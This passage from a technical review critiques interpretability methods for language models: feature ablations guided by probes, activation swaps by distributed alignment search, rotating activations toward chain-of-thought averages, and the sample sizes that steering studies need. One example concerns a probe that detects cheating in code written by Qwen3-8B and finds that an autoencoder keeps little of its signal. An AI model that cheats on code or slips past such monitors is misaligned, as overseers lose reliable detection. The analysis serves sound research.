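| Whole direction | 18.1 | not reported |
| Features with the largest contribution to the score | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
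| Features closest to the probe's direction | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Features with the largest gradient | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8 | 0.00 |

Removing the features closest to the probe's direction changed the probe's score about three times as much as removing the shared features did, but flipped half as many answers. The size of the change to the activations doesn't explain why fewer answers flipped, since removing the closest features took away 13.9 percent of the activation's length and removing the shared ones took away only 5.7 percent. Researchers who judged these ablations by the probe's score would have wrongly concluded that the closest features had more effect on the answers.

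Still, the probe was a better guide to which features affect answers than the paper's title suggests. A feature can point almost exactly along the probe's direction and contribute nothing to its score because the feature is rarely active. If w·dᵢ is 0.9 and fᵢ is 0, the contribution is 0, while a feature with values of 0.3 and 10 contributes 3. When Tiwari and colleagues accounted for activity, they found 16 features that flipped nearly as many answers as the whole direction did. They learned which features to include from the probe's score alone, without using the model's answers.

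In a test with 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40.3 to 33.0 percent. Tiwari and colleagues take the consistent direction of the flips as a sign that the features are causal. Some of the imbalance arises because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 statements and "False" to only 90. The removal flipped 12 percent of the "True" answers and 4 percent of the "False" ones. The features clearly affect the answer, but they seem to affect how readily the model answers "True" more than how well it judges the statements.

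This method also requires the autoencoder to capture the information the probe uses. For a probe that detects cheating in code written by Qwen3-8B, the autoencoder preserved only 26 percent of the probe's score. Removing the 50 features that seemed most important flipped 32.7 percent of the probe's predictions on the reconstructed activations but only 2.1 percent on the real ones. So an ablation that has no effect may not have removed the signal at all.

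### Swapping a success and a failure

A swap replaces part of an activation with the same part of another real activation. Adding a large multiple of a vector can create an activation that the model would never produce. A swap reduces this risk, though a mixture of two activations can still be unusual. If swapping a few dimensions changes a wrong answer into a right one, those dimensions carry information that affects the answer.

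Distributed alignment search, which Cho and colleagues adopt from Wu and colleagues (2023), looks for the dimensions to swap:

1. Choose a number of dimensions k and start with k perpendicular directions of length 1, which form the columns of a matrix R.
2. Take an activation h from an incorrect answer and an activation s from a correct one.
3. Replace the part of h that lies along these directions with the corresponding part of s, which gives h′ = h + RRᵀ(s − h).
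4. Check whether the output changes from "incorrect" to "correct", and do the same with the roles reversed.
5. Adjust R so that more swaps change the output, and continue with new pairs.
6. Repeat the search with other values of k.

Suppose h is (1, 2), s is (3, 1) and the only direction is (0.8, −0.6). The scores along this direction are −0.4 for h and 1.8 for s, so the swap adds 2.2 × (0.8, −0.6) to h. The result, (2.76, 0.68), has the same score as s but keeps h's component perpendicular to the direction.

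The strength of the evidence depends on what "output" means in step 4. In a full test, the model continues its run from the altered activation and the researchers look at its answer. Cho and colleagues instead used stored activations without running the model, so the output was a classifier's prediction. Their finding that the causal effect fits in at most five dimensions therefore describes the number needed to change the classifier's prediction, not the number the model uses when it writes an answer.

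Even for the classifier, five dimensions is not a sharp limit. The AUROC peaked at between one and five dimensions in the five models tested, but with one dimension it was never more than 0.011 below the peak. For Qwen2-7B, it was 0.909 with one dimension, 0.916 with three and 0.894 with 32. With differences this small, one dimension may do as well as five. If the classifier is linear, we should expect this, because its prediction depends on only one direction. The AUROC doesn't measure how often a swap succeeded.

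In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B questions from 25 reasoning tasks, once with a chain-of-thought prompt and once with a direct-answer prompt. They replaced the activation at the end of the direct-answer prompt with the activation from each token of the chain of thought in turn, and ran the model after each swap. They labeled the activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" otherwise. About 17 percent of Llama's activations were recovering.

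For each question, they averaged the recovering and the failed activations separately. They then rotated the activation at the end of the direct-answer prompt to point along one of these averages or a combination of them, without changing its length. The table shows Llama's average accuracy over the 25 tasks.

| Prompt or rotation | Accuracy (%) | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46 | 1 |
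| Chain of thought | 69 | 197 |
| Toward the question's recovering average | 80 | 17 |
| Toward the recovering average minus half the failed one | 85 | 19 |
| Toward the question's failed average | 9 | 4 |
| Toward a direction averaged over the task | 46 | 8 |

These large effects show that the activation at this point can determine the answer. But the activations were grouped for averaging using the correct answers. On a true-or-false question, an activation that makes the model say "True" counts as recovering whenever "True" is right, whether or not it contains any reasoning, so the average carries the answer itself. Some of the gap between 80 and 9 percent therefore comes from how the activations were grouped.

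On tasks that need calculation, the activation seems to do more than supply an answer. The rotated model wrote an average of 39 tokens on GSM8K, including short steps such as "$21 + $50 = $71". The rotation may have started a brief chain of thought, provided some of the numbers, or both.

The last row is the most relevant to success directions. A direction averaged over a task's questions left accuracy at 46 percent, even though Mehrafarin and Konstas tested it on the same questions they had used to compute it. Training a model to predict each question's direction from the direct-answer prompt gave no gain either. So the useful part of the swap was specific to each question, and a successful swap is not evidence that the model has a single direction for success. This fits Miglani and colleagues' explanation for failing programs, that each failure needs its own repair.

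### How many problems a test needs

Even a well-designed intervention establishes little if it uses too few problems. When Nwadike and colleagues steered along the difference of means in ChainSearch, 5 of 256 answers changed from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. Because they ran the same problems with and without steering, only the changed answers matter. If b answers improve and c get worse out of n, the change in accuracy and its standard error are

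d = (b − c) / n

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here d is 0.4 points with a standard error of 1.2 points, so the 95 percent interval, d ± 1.96 SE, is roughly −2 to +3 points. That rules out a gain as large as COMPASS's 17 points on GSM8K, but not a gain of 1 or 2 points. For the optimized vector, with 5 answers improved and 3 worsened, the interval is about −1 to +3 points. For the probe's weights, with 3 improved and 7 worsened, it is about −4 to +1. These intervals are approximate because so few answers changed.

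Testing the steered and unsteered model on the same problems makes the comparison much more sensitive. The model solves about 71 percent of the problems, so if the two runs had used different sets of 256, the standard error would have been 4 points instead of 1.2. Using all 16,114 test problems would also have narrowed the interval, to 0.3 points either side of the estimate if answers changed at the same rate.

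Testing many settings can also produce false gains. If steering had no effect, about 5 percent of settings would still fall outside their 95 percent intervals, and half of those would look like gains. That is about six of the 236 settings in ChainSearch, so one good result from a search of this size needs a second test on new problems.

The control experiment for COMPASS on MATH-500 has the opposite problem, a positive result that is too small for its sample. Llama-3.1-8B solved 45.0 percent of 500 problems with steering and 40.8 percent without it. If we treat the runs as separate samples, the standard error is

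√(0.450 × 0.550 / 500 + 0.408 × 0.592 / 500) ≈ 0.031

The gain of 4.2 points is then about 1.3 standard errors, with an interval from −2 to +10 points. The 3.9-point advantage over random heads is about 1.2 standard errors. On the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, the gain of 16.9 points is about ten standard errors.

Dutta and colleagues ran the same 500 problems with and without steering, so the paired formula is better, but it requires the number of answers that changed in each direction. The two accuracies give only the net gain of 21 problems. If steering fixed 60 answers and spoiled 39, that gain is 2.1 standard errors, and chance is an unlikely explanation. If it fixed 90 and spoiled 69, the gain is only 1.7 standard errors.
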